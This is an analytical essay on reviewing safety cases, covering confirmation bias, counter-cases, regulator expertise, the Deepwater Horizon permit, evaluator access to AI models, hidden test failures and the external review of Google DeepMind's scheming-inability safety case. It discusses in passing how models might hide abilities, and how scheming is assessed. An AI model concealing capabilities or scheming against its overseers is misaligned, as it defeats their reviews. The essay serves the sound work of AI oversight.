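In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a thread on the same mailing list, one contributor separated Leveson's observation from her explanation. The observation is that regulators who use safety cases are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is acceptably safe than regulators who check for specified precautions. The contributor allowed that this might be true of the American oil industry, but objected to calling the cause "confirmation bias". The distinction is useful because researchers could check the observation by counting wrong approvals, without knowing what the regulators were thinking.

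A message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* claims that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in both civil aviation certification and safety-case proceedings. The writer knew assessors in both systems and saw no systematic bias in either group. This is one insider's impression, and assessors who shared a bias would be unlikely to notice it in each other.

### Making doubt part of the procedure

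If the task encourages the wrong attitude, a different task might encourage a better one. The simplest change is to start by assuming that the system is unsafe, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation advises. This affects unresolved problems most. A team that assumes the Nimrod is safe sees an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, whereas a team that assumes it is unsafe sees a reason not to fly. The second team would consider a safety case with 40% of its hazards open far from ready to sign. The regulator also warns its inspectors about safety cases that defer problems to an action plan with uncertain timescales. BAE's reports did much the same when they recommended only "further work" on many open hazards.

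Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that the purpose of a safety case is to manage risk. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, who thought that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". These are sensible changes, but a team could adopt the wording without changing its assumptions.

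In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a method for building assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. They regard confirmation bias as a natural concern because the people writing a case are arguing in favour of the system. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually visit only occasionally and mostly towards the end, so Bloomfield and Rushby want the writers themselves to look for reasons to doubt at every step.

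Authors who use the method search systematically for defeaters and record each one with its answer, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think a claim is false, from an undercutting defeater, which is only a reason to doubt it. The fact that the shutdown system would miss three real faults in ten rebuts the claim that it is safe enough. If nobody has compared the test's faults with the plant's, that undercuts the claim without showing it is false.

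Safety case authors must then defeat each defeater, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt, a risk they knowingly leave in place. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes these options while applying the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. If a significant doubt remains, the top-level claim has failed.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be under a counterclaim, a statement that the claim is false. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the shutdown system catches 95% of all faults, whatever their type, and the counterclaim is that it catches everything except power failures. In a test of 100 faults, five of them power failures, the system catches 95. A system that fits the counterclaim would be certain to get this result, while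 one that fits the claim would have only about an 18% chance of catching exactly 95, because the number would vary by luck. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer the claim to this counterclaim, and an author who has written both down can see that the next step is to find out which faults the system missed.

The most ambitious technique is to write a counter-case, a full assurance case for the opposite of the top-level claim. A counter-case for the Nimrod could have been short. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, the ducts reached about 400 degrees, leaking fuel could touch them, and the bay had no fire suppression. Anyone assigned to write it would probably have found the fire risk, which Haddon-Cave called obvious.

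Bloomfield and Rushby hoped to reduce bias without making authors impossible to satisfy. They wanted to avoid the excessive caution that leads people to collect unnecessary evidence and even to reject good systems.

### Whether procedure can replace willingness

Requiring reviewers to write a counter-case can partly make up for an unwillingness to doubt. Anna checked only that the successes in the test log added up to 95. To write a counter-case, she would have had to look at the failures, and she would probably have noticed the five missed power failures. Her manager could also have sent back an empty list of defeaters. Without a written list, nobody could see that she hadn't thought of any.

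On the Nimrod, the procedure for listing dangers had worked, and H73 was on the list. The failure came when the project team had to decide how much H73 mattered. A technique for finding doubts doesn't provide a way to judge how serious they are.

Assurance 2.0 has the same gap. The researchers who applied it to the cyber misuse case found that there might well be "significant and sustained doubt" about one piece of evidence, which could have been enough to defeat the whole case. For the sake of the exercise, they assumed that the remaining doubt was minor. They also noted that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for the numerical measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim. Assuming the doubt away is reasonable in a worked example, but a team that already thought its system was safe could do the same in a real safety case, and its paperwork would look just as thorough. The list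 of possible defeaters for autonomous systems includes "personal bias has affected the case", which is worth checking, but the person who checks may be the one with the bias.

Auditors don't necessarily notice when a safety case is inadequate. In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave quoted Major Holden, a former railway inspector who gave evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Holden complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

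Another approach is to involve people who already want to know whether the system is safe. An air force commander pointed out after the Nimrod crash that air and ground crews have "the greatest personal interest" in safety, and Haddon-Cave recommended giving them a major role in writing safety cases. That seems right, but consultants told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that employees who help to produce a safety case feel ownership of it, which can bring "stronger commitment to the arguments". This commitment helps when people have to follow the safety case but makes it harder for them to find its flaws. It might be better to ask the crews to write the case against it.

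There is little evidence on whether any of these techniques changes the result. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) states that its approach reduces confirmation bias by actively searching for defeaters, but testing this would require a comparison with people who don't search for them. A NASA report (2016) on techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments found that the techniques' proponents rarely test them in controlled experiments.

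The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case comes closer to a trial of Assurance 2.0. The reviewers, including Bloomfield himself, used the method to find the case's weaknesses, although *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* records that the two who weighed the evidence numerically found the outputs "not directly useful". These reviewers spent months looking for holes in another organisation's argument, so they were already willing to doubt it. Their experience suggests that the method helps willing reviewers, but leaves open whether it would help Anna.

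Researchers could directly test whether writing a counter-case makes engineers more willing to doubt a safety case. They could give engineers a safety case with a hidden flaw for a system with a reassuring history, ask half of them to write a counter-case, and compare how many in each group reject the system. Leveson's broader claim would need evidence from real approvals. If some companies put the same equipment through both civil aviation certification and safety-case review, researchers could look for products on which the two processes disagreed and check which decision later experience supported.

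## The reviewer's technical competence

The reviewer, Ben, badly wanted to find a problem with the shutdown system but missed it because he lacked technical competence. Technical competence consists of at least three abilities: seeing what is missing from a safety case, asking a question that the proponent cannot answer with generalities, and judging the answer.

Omissions are often the hardest flaws to notice, because the document gives no sign of them. For example, the manufacturer's safety case does not compare how common each type of fault is in the test and in the plant. A reviewer will notice this only if she already has an idea of what a complete case would contain.

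Suppose that, after a hint from a colleague, Ben asks whether the test was representative. The manufacturer replies that it covered every type of fault and followed normal industry practice, which is true but doesn't help him. He would do better to ask what share of the simulated faults were power failures, and what share of the plant's recorded faults were. The manufacturer would then have to answer 5% and 30%, or admit that it doesn't know.

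Now suppose the manufacturer gives the numbers but adds that two-thirds of the plant's power failures were dips of less than a second, which the system can ride through. To judge this answer, Ben needs to know whether it is plausible for this kind of controller, whether the plant's logs record short dips accurately, and whether anyone has tested the system on them. He also has to recalculate the miss rate. If the manufacturer is right, the system will miss about one real fault in ten, not three in ten. If the plant can tolerate only one in twenty, that is still twice the limit, so the manufacturer's answer would be true and relevant but would not justify its claim.

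People can have one of these abilities without the others. An accident investigator who has seen unrepresentative tests before might notice the missing comparison, but be unable to tell whether the system survives short dips because he has never worked on control systems. An engineer who designs controllers could quickly settle the question about dips, but might never ask about the mix of faults because everyone she works with tests this way. An agency that hires only for knowledge of the technology may get people who are much better at judging answers than at noticing gaps.

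### How much expertise is enough

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a specialist field's work. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language, which people can acquire by spending a long time among practitioners without learning to do the work themselves.

Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, tested his own fluency in their field. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, and nine researchers tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins.

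A safety reviewer with this kind of fluency can follow the argument, ask pointed questions and recognise when an engineer has changed the subject. But the researchers in Collins's test were comparing explanations of things that physicists already understood. A safety reviewer's job is closer to finding a mistake that physicists have overlooked in a new detector design, and the test doesn't show that Collins could have done that.

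Judging some answers also requires contributory expertise. When an AI developer reports that a model failed a test for a dangerous ability, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out with better prompts, tools or extra training. A reviewer with interactional expertise can ask how long the testers spent and what they tried. Someone who has done such work is much more likely to know whether, say, forty hours was a serious attempt.

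A review team therefore needs interactional expertise across the whole safety case and contributory expertise on the few points that decide it. British nuclear regulators expect a similar division of expertise from the companies that run nuclear sites.

### The intelligent customer

An intelligent customer is an organisation with enough in-house expertise to specify, understand and judge technical work done by others. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out what this involves in a guide for its inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024). The organisation must understand where and when it needs work done, specify that work, set suitable standards for it, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it.

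ONR places this duty on the licensee, the company licensed to operate the nuclear site, when it uses contractors. The licensee may pay contractors to do work that affects safety, but cannot pass its legal responsibility to them. ONR links poor decisions about contractors to several accidents and near misses, including the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on Deepwater Horizon in 2010.

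A licensee may hire a contractor to prepare a safety case, but must then make sure that the contractor has suitable people, follows an appropriate method and uses the correct data and assumptions. The licensee should understand the limits of the analysis, be able to challenge it, and lead in presenting the arguments to the regulator, but it need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself. This competence is close to interactional expertise, although ONR does not use the term.

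An inspector assesses a licensee's capability by asking it to explain particular pieces of work. The inspector asks how the licensee decided that it needed outside expertise, wrote the specification, assessed the technical quality of the bids, chose the contractor and judged that the finished work was good enough. These questions are hard to answer with generalities because each concerns a decision that somebody at the company made.

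The inspector also looks at the people in intelligent customer posts. The licensee should identify these posts on its "nuclear baseline", a record of the staff and skills it needs for safety, and show that their holders are competent. It should plan for the loss of any of these people, especially where only one person can do the job. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure arrangement, but accepts "embedded contractors" whom the licensee trains and manages like its own staff.

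The design authority is a related but separate function, which ONR describes in *Design Authority Capability* (2025). It is the part of the licensee's organisation responsible for keeping the plant's design sound throughout its life. It should be independent of the people who run the plant, with a reporting line to the board and the power to reject design changes. If it thinks the plant is operating unsafely, it can recommend that operations stop.

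A design authority needs deeper knowledge than an intelligent customer needs for an ordinary contract. It should understand in detail why the design is as it is, know the research behind it, and be able to reproduce the design calculations if necessary. Few licensees have all of this expertise themselves, so the design authority may assign parts of the plant to "Responsible Designers", such as the firms that originally designed them, and act as an intelligent customer for their work. ONR's inspection guide *LC 26* (2025) says a licensee needs enough design authority and intelligent customer capability to define all work specifications and review the completed work.

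A frontier AI developer would struggle to meet the design authority's standard even for its own models. Its engineers choose the architecture, data and training method, but they do not write most of a model's behaviour and often cannot explain it in detail.

### From operator to regulator

ONR's guides on the intelligent customer concern operators and their contractors, so applying the idea to a regulator and a proponent takes some argument.

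A licensee needs to understand its contractors' work because it must decide whether to accept that work and remains responsible for the decision. The same reason applies to a regulator, which must decide whether to accept somebody else's work and cannot leave that decision to the applicant. The regulator therefore needs enough knowledge to question a safety case, see its limits and evaluate it.

A licensee chooses its contractor, writes the specification and can refuse to pay. A regulator has no such relationship with an applicant, and creating one would be unwise, because a regulator that specified the design would end up reviewing its own decisions.

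The regulator has less control than a customer over the contents of the safety case. A customer who wants a comparison between the test's faults and the plant's can require it in the contract, but a regulator has to notice when it is missing, and so is likely to need more skill in spotting gaps. The regulator can recover some control by publishing what it expects a safety case to contain and by agreeing early what the operator will submit, as ONR does.

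A licensee may run one plant for decades, and an inspector responsible for several will not know each of them as well. But the inspector can compare plants, and may see that one licensee has left out something the others included. This advantage is smaller in frontier AI, where there are few developers to compare.

When a regulator hires consultants to help with a review, it becomes a customer in the ordinary sense, and the whole definition applies. It has to know what to ask for, supervise the consultants and judge their work. An agency that hires consultants because it lacks its own expertise will find all three difficult.

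ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) lists as a strategic risk that ONR may lack the right skills, which could lower the quality of its regulatory work. ONR's budget for the year is £110.8 million, almost the same as the year before.

### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while its crew was finishing BP's Macondo well. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior. In its 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that federal regulation of the industry had suffered for years from "a deepening deficit of technical expertise", political and industry pressure, and a lack of resources.

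One permit shows how this could affect a decision. Four days before the explosion, BP asked to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the sea floor to help seal the well when the rig left. MMS rules normally limited such plugs to 1,000 feet, but officials could approve an alternative that was at least as safe. According to the Commission's account, reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), an official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. Speaking to BP had persuaded him that the company needed the depth to install a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds equipment at the top of the well in place. It was not clear what, if anything, he did to check that the plan was as safe as a shallower plug.

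The official did discuss the request and got a specific answer. But the answer explained why BP wanted a deep plug, while the rule required him to decide whether a deep plug was as safe. BP had also said it would use a longer plug to make up for the depth. This bore on safety, and somebody needed to judge whether the extra length was enough.

The episode also shows why reviewing a safety case takes more expertise than checking compliance with a fixed rule. An official can check whether a plug is more than 1,000 feet down without knowing why the limit exists. When a company asks for an exception, arguing that its own method is equally safe, the official has to judge that argument, much as he would with a small safety case. If a regulator replaces most of its rules with safety cases, its staff will have to make this kind of judgement much more often.

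The permit alone is limited evidence of incompetence. The Commission also describes industry pressure to speed up approvals, and an expert in a hurry might have made the same decision. The plug was also not the only problem. MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether anything leaks in, and the misreading of this test was a major contributor to the blowout. But the Commission concluded that even with the money and political support to write better rules, MMS would have lacked people with the expertise and training to enforce them effectively.

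Its co-chairs were blunter. Bob Graham said that regulators had been "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, 2011). William Reilly said at a hearing in December 2010 that they had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology (Government Executive, *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, 2010).

Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* offers more telling evidence, quoting three MMS employees' recollections from a Commission staff paper. Senior officials had asked what they would do if the government took over the effort to stop the leak, and two said they would hire one of the major oil companies. The third said he could count on one hand the colleagues he would trust with key decisions in an operation of that size. Three people is a small sample, and their recollections concern emergency response more than permit review,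 but they had little reason to understate their own agency's abilities.

Pay made the shortage hard to fix. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), one of the agencies that replaced MMS, introduced a salary incentive for geologists, geophysicists and petroleum engineers in most of its Gulf locations. It explained in *Ocean Energy Safety Advisory Committee (OESC)* that it was competing for them with the oil industry, where private firms did not face the government's limits on pay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed the Interior Department bureaus that oversee oil and gas. Most of their offices reported continuing difficulty filling vacancies, particularly for petroleum engineers and geologists, and many officials worried about losing staff to the companies. GAO also found a wide gap between government and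 industry pay.

The department then raised salaries for key staff and helped more of them repay student loans. Six years after the explosion, GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) reported that the department did not know whether these measures or its training were working. So the American experience shows that low pay makes recruitment harder, but gives little evidence of how much raising pay improves reviews.

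### Staffing at public AI bodies

Public bodies that review frontier AI also compete for staff with the companies they examine. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to estimate how many staff such a body would need. They found that public agencies employ more people, and a higher proportion of technical specialists, when they carry out audits themselves than when they oversee private auditors. At the US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams.

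They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people gathering evidence on a single threat. They call this a first, simplistic estimate. They scaled the staffing of other regulators to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year, though an industry's size is only a rough guide to how much auditing it needs. The industry is now much larger, so the same method would give a higher figure.

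Official figures from 2025 are at the low end of this range. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission reported more than 125 people in its AI Office, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators. The AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so it has good reason to employ lawyers. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models by agreement with developers and did not license them.

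In its 2025 job adverts, the British institute said that most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000. That is high for the British civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers.

However, headcount is a poor measure of competence. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took fewer than 80 working days in total. At that rate, fewer than ten full-time people could review two dozen such cases a year, though repeating a developer's tests or designing new ones would take far longer.

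ONR's concern about posts that only one person can fill also applies here. Suppose an institute of 100 people has one specialist who can tell whether a developer tried hard enough to draw out a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a developer hires her, the institute can no longer judge that question, even though it has lost only 1% of its staff. A published list of the questions that only one or two people at an institute can judge would be more informative than its total headcount.

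### Where to find competent reviewers

Permanent specialists are the obvious source of competence, because they learn what a good safety case looks like by reading many and remember what a company promised last time. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies highly for independence because these bodies work under public scrutiny, but describe their resources as inflexible. A government department cannot quickly hire five experts on a new kind of risk, and may not be able to afford them.

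Another option is a technical support organisation, a standing body that carries out analysis for a regulator. GRS does this for nuclear safety authorities in Germany. In the United States, the Department of Energy's national laboratories played a similar role after the Macondo blowout, when the government brought in scientists and engineers from three of them. The Commission credited such capabilities with helping to diagnose the state of the blowout preventer, the valve assembly meant to seal a well in an emergency.

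The American government therefore had relevant expertise before the explosion, but in a different department from the official who approved the plug. A support organisation can help only if somebody at the regulator realises that a question is difficult enough to send to it.

Consultants are quicker to hire and may know a narrow subject better than anyone on the regulator's staff. They may also work for the companies under review. Stein and colleagues warn that many auditors appointed by public bodies have conflicts of interest because they do consulting work at the same time. ONR's concern about depending on contractors with scarce knowledge also applies, because a regulator may have no substitute if its only expert takes a job with the proponent.

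Recruits from industry bring contributory expertise. Someone who has run safety tests at an AI company knows which steps teams skip before a deadline and what a rushed result looks like. But the field moves fast, so their knowledge soon goes out of date. Their most detailed knowledge is also of their former employer, whose cases a regulator might sensibly keep them from reviewing for a while.

The best source of competence depends on which ability the regulator lacks. Judging an answer is relatively easy to outsource, because the regulator can write down the question and send it to a specialist. Noticing what is missing is harder to outsource, since a regulator that doesn't know about a gap cannot ask a specialist to fill it. It could hire consultants to search for gaps, but it would still need to tell a thorough search from a superficial one. A regulator with a small budget should therefore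 first hire staff who can find gaps and frame questions, and borrow specialists to judge the answers.

### The assumptions that experts bring

A serious objection is that the most relevant expertise exists mainly inside the firms. Very few people have trained a frontier model without working for one of a handful of developers. A public body that hires from those developers also takes on its recruits' beliefs about which risks are real and which tests are good enough. Interactional expertise doesn't avoid the problem, because outsiders acquire it by talking to the same people. The same worry arises in aviation, where the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking of the 737 MAX.

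Offshore drilling shows that an industry and its regulator can share a mistaken assumption. The US National Academies found that both industry and government seemed to have wrongly trusted the blowout preventer as a fail-safe. Hiring more drilling engineers might have made MMS better at judging permits without making its staff more likely to question that trust.

But reports over the years had already documented the blowout preventer's inadequacies. A regulator could have read them without having worked on a rig. A reliability engineer from aviation or nuclear power could have asked how often blowout preventers had failed when crews needed them, and understood the answer. The shared assumption persisted despite the available evidence against it.

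The objection also exaggerates how much of the necessary knowledge only the firms have. Any good statistician could have told Ben what he was missing, and the software accidents that weakened Google DeepMind's safety case had nothing to do with AI. Many people outside AI companies understand statistics, computer security and past accidents, and they are less likely to share the companies' beliefs about what is normal.

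The objection still has some force, because some questions, such as whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, may need someone who has done the work at a leading company. A public body could choose a specialist from a rival developer, although rivals may share many of the same assumptions. It could also have an outsider frame the question and require the specialist to explain the answer in enough detail for a second person to check it. A former insider who believes that forty hours of testing is enough would then have to say why, and the outsider could ask whether longer testing had ever found anything more.

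## How missing information limits a reviewer's questions

A reviewer must know when the testers stopped before she can ask whether longer testing would have found more. Most pointed questions depend on a fact like this. Clara had only the manufacturer's summary of the shutdown test, so she couldn't ask about the power failures.

Clara could have asked, "Is there anything else I should know?" That question assumes almost nothing, but the manufacturer could have answered it with "no" or a page of generalities, and she would have had no way to tell that the answer was poor.

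### Unanswered, vague and unasked questions

Clara's lack of information could leave her in one of three positions.

A reviewer might ask a good question and get no answer. If she requests the test log and the manufacturer refuses, she still doesn't know about the power failures it records, but she knows she hasn't seen the log. She can record the refusal and withhold her approval until the log arrives.

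A reviewer might know what to ask about but lack the facts to make her question specific. Suppose she has seen control equipment malfunction during power failures at other plants and asks how this system handles them. The manufacturer truthfully replies that the test included power failures and that the system handled 95% of all faults. If she had known that the test included five power failures and that the system missed all five, she could have asked about those misses, which this reply doesn't address.

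Or she might not know there is anything to ask. Suppose the system also freezes if somebody updates its software while the backup battery is charging. A technician saw this happen once in the workshop, restarted the system and mentioned it to a colleague over lunch. Nothing in the summary would make Clara think of batteries and updates, and her standard form has no questions about them.

A duty to answer helps when the manufacturer refuses a reviewer's question, and detailed records help when her question is too vague. When she has no question at all, she needs permission to look around without first saying what she is looking for. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about AI. It lists a "searching attitude" alongside access among six requirements for effective outside scrutiny, because standard tests cannot find every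 risk. It also warns that a developer that controls the scope of a review can put important questions off-limits, and that whoever controls access in effect has a veto.

A refusal to answer a reviewer's question leaves a letter on file. A vague answer is also on record, and a later expert may find it unconvincing. If the reviewer never asks the question, there is no record of it, so a later auditor cannot see that it was missing.

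### What each kind of access lets a reviewer ask

Outside evaluators of AI models can receive different kinds of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send the model requests and read its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and alter all of the model's internal calculations.

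Suppose a model fails to help with a simulated cyberattack. Evaluators with black-box access can ask whether different instructions would change the result, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible instructions. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model can also ask whether it has the ability but doesn't show it.

Other questions concern the company's own tests, and no amount of access to the model will answer them.

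| What the reviewer has | A question it makes possible | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The published safety case | Does the evidence support a claim this broad? | Anything the company left out |
| Queries to the system | Does the result change if we set the task differently? | Abilities that the reviewer's attempts don't bring out |
| The system's internals | Does further training bring out an ability that the system didn't show? | What the company tried and what it found |
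| Test records | How many runs were there, and what happened in the failures? | What nobody wrote down |
| Conversations with staff | What worried you that isn't in the file? | What staff don't know or won't say |

Having one kind of access doesn't give a reviewer the others. An engineer who takes the shutdown system apart and tests every relay still doesn't know how often the manufacturer tested it, and a reviewer with the complete log may never have touched the system. Only a conversation with the technician, or a lucky experiment, would reveal the problem with the battery.

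Charnock and colleagues also grade how much a company discloses about its internal tests. At the lowest level, the company gives only general assertions, such as yes-or-no statements, which may be true but give the reviewer no detail to question. OpenAI once gave METR a statement of this kind, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. At the middle level, the company explains its methods and reports its sample sizes and how often it ran the tests. At the highest, it provides full reports and transcripts.

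Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a company's governance records and its records of how it allocates computing power. Computing records could be especially useful because they might show that a company ran more tests than it reported. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

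Reviewers need time because answers prompt new questions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. This mostly limits them to the questions they prepared beforehand.

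Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict some access. An evaluator who learns how to get past a model's safeguards could misuse or leak that knowledge, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with measures such as non-disclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms and remote access that keeps the model on their own servers. The risks also vary greatly with the question. For example, a company that says how many times it ran a test reveals almost nothing that a rival or an attacker could use.

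### Ten passes from an unknown number of tests

The number of tests can matter more than anything else in the file. Suppose that a sound system passes each test with probability 0.95, that a deficient one passes with probability 0.70, and that test results are independent. A company sends a reviewer records of ten tests, all passes.

If the company ran exactly ten tests, passing all ten is strong evidence that the system is sound. A sound system does so with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and a deficient one with probability about 0.028. The result is about 21 times as likely if the system is sound. If 20% of such systems are deficient, the result lowers the chance that this one is deficient to about 1%.

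Now suppose the company kept testing until it had ten passes and sent only those ten records, all of them genuine. A sound system would reach ten passes sooner, but either system would certainly reach them eventually. The ten records are then equally likely whether the system is sound or deficient, so the chance that it is deficient stays at 20%.

The evidence that the reviewer needs is in the number of tests:

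| Tests needed for ten passes | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 10 | Sound, by about 21 to 1 |
| 11 | Sound, by about 3.5 to 1 |
| 12 | Deficient, by about 1.7 to 1 |
| 13 | Deficient, by about 10 to 1 |
| 14 | Deficient, by about 61 to 1 |

Each failure multiplies the odds that the system is deficient by six, because a deficient system fails 30% of its tests and a sound one only 5%. The company's plan for when to stop testing does not affect these odds. A company that meant to stop at ten tests and one that meant to continue until ten passes provide equally good evidence if both report every result. A company weakens the evidence by hiding how many tests it ran.

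The evidence weakens even if a reviewer only suspects that the company hid failures. A reviewer who has never heard of selective reporting will put the odds in favour of a sound system at 21 to 1. For a reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the company kept testing until it had ten passes, and a 90% chance that it ran ten tests and would have reported any failure, the odds are about 5 to 1. If she thinks the two equally likely, they are about 1.6 to 1.

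Any statistician would know to ask how many tests the company ran, but even an honest answer may mislead her. Suppose the engineers ran 14 tests and threw out all four failures because they decided that the test rig had been faulty. They never checked the rig after a pass. They sincerely believe that they ran ten valid tests, so they answer "ten". The reviewer also has to ask how many runs they discarded and why, and she is much more likely to do so if she has seen a log with gaps in its numbering.

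Missing information is a practical problem for AI, because outsiders usually see only what companies publish. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely makes clear the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

### When silence is bad news

Some economists have been more optimistic about undisclosed evidence, because buyers can treat silence as a bad sign. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie.

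If a seller says that a box holds "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. A seller with a full box of 100 apples gains by saying so. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by speaking, and so on down to one. Grossman concludes that even a monopolist who will never see the customer again does best to disclose everything.

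Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses what data to give a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding information, the regulator should assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is then to disclose everything.

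If this argument held in safety review, Clara could treat a missing test log as a bad one, and companies would hurry to publish theirs. But it requires outsiders to know that the evidence exists. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's regulator can tell when something is missing. A reviewer who receives ten passing results doesn't know whether the company ran an eleventh test.

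Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any information to release, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

The apple example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and one seller in four hasn't counted and can't prove it. Out of 100 sellers, 25 haven't counted, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Of the 75 who have counted, about 25 have fewer than 33 apples, with an average of about 17. If all these sellers stay silent, their boxes hold about 33 apples on average, so buyers will expect about 33 from a silent seller. Sellers who have counted more than 33 therefore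 gain by saying so, while those who have counted fewer do better to stay silent. Even if only one seller in a hundred hadn't counted, those who had counted fewer than about nine apples would say nothing.

If reviewers have even a small doubt about whether evidence exists, the worst results can stay hidden, and those matter most in safety. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed data showing that their products were harmful. The public could infer little from the companies' silence because it did not know the studies existed.

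A company can also choose to remain uninformed. In Dye's model, managers don't choose whether to be informed, but an AI developer decides which tests to run. Anderljung and colleagues warn that developers may have incentives to "put blinders on". If a company expects to have to disclose a bad result, it may prefer not to run the test.

Grossman's argument also assumes that the seller can easily explain the evidence. He gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers. The doctor might have to teach a patient four years of medical school to explain that research in detail. Much safety evidence is just as hard to explain to an outsider.

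Outsiders need to know what evidence exists, even when they can't see it. If a company had to register each test before running it, reviewers would notice a missing result and could reason about it as Grossman's buyers do. Voluntary lists are less useful, because a company can leave awkward results off them.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company clarified the intent behind its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had little to work from except the detailed published paper and other public documents.

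The reviewers lacked several things they considered necessary, so they made substitutes, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes in its appendices.

| What the reviewers lacked | What they used instead |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supported | A list of 14 possible purposes, then the standards appropriate for a deployment decision |
| A definition of severe harm | Thresholds based on New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and a British government risk scale |
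| A model of the system | Their own, with 11 components |
| A description of where and how the company would use the system | Two readings, one covering Google DeepMind and the other all of Google |
| A hazard analysis | Their own account of how the model could cause severe harm |

Some substitutes for the missing information worked well. The reviewers modelled the system as 11 components, including the people who set its tasks, the software that assembles its instructions, its memory, its tools and its monitors. They concluded that the company had tested only one of these, the language model itself. They therefore asked whether a model that seemed unaware of its circumstances in a short test might learn about them in use, from its memory or from documents that people gave it. They could ask this because they knew how companies usually build such systems, but they couldn't make the question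 specific because they didn't know which tools and memory this system had.

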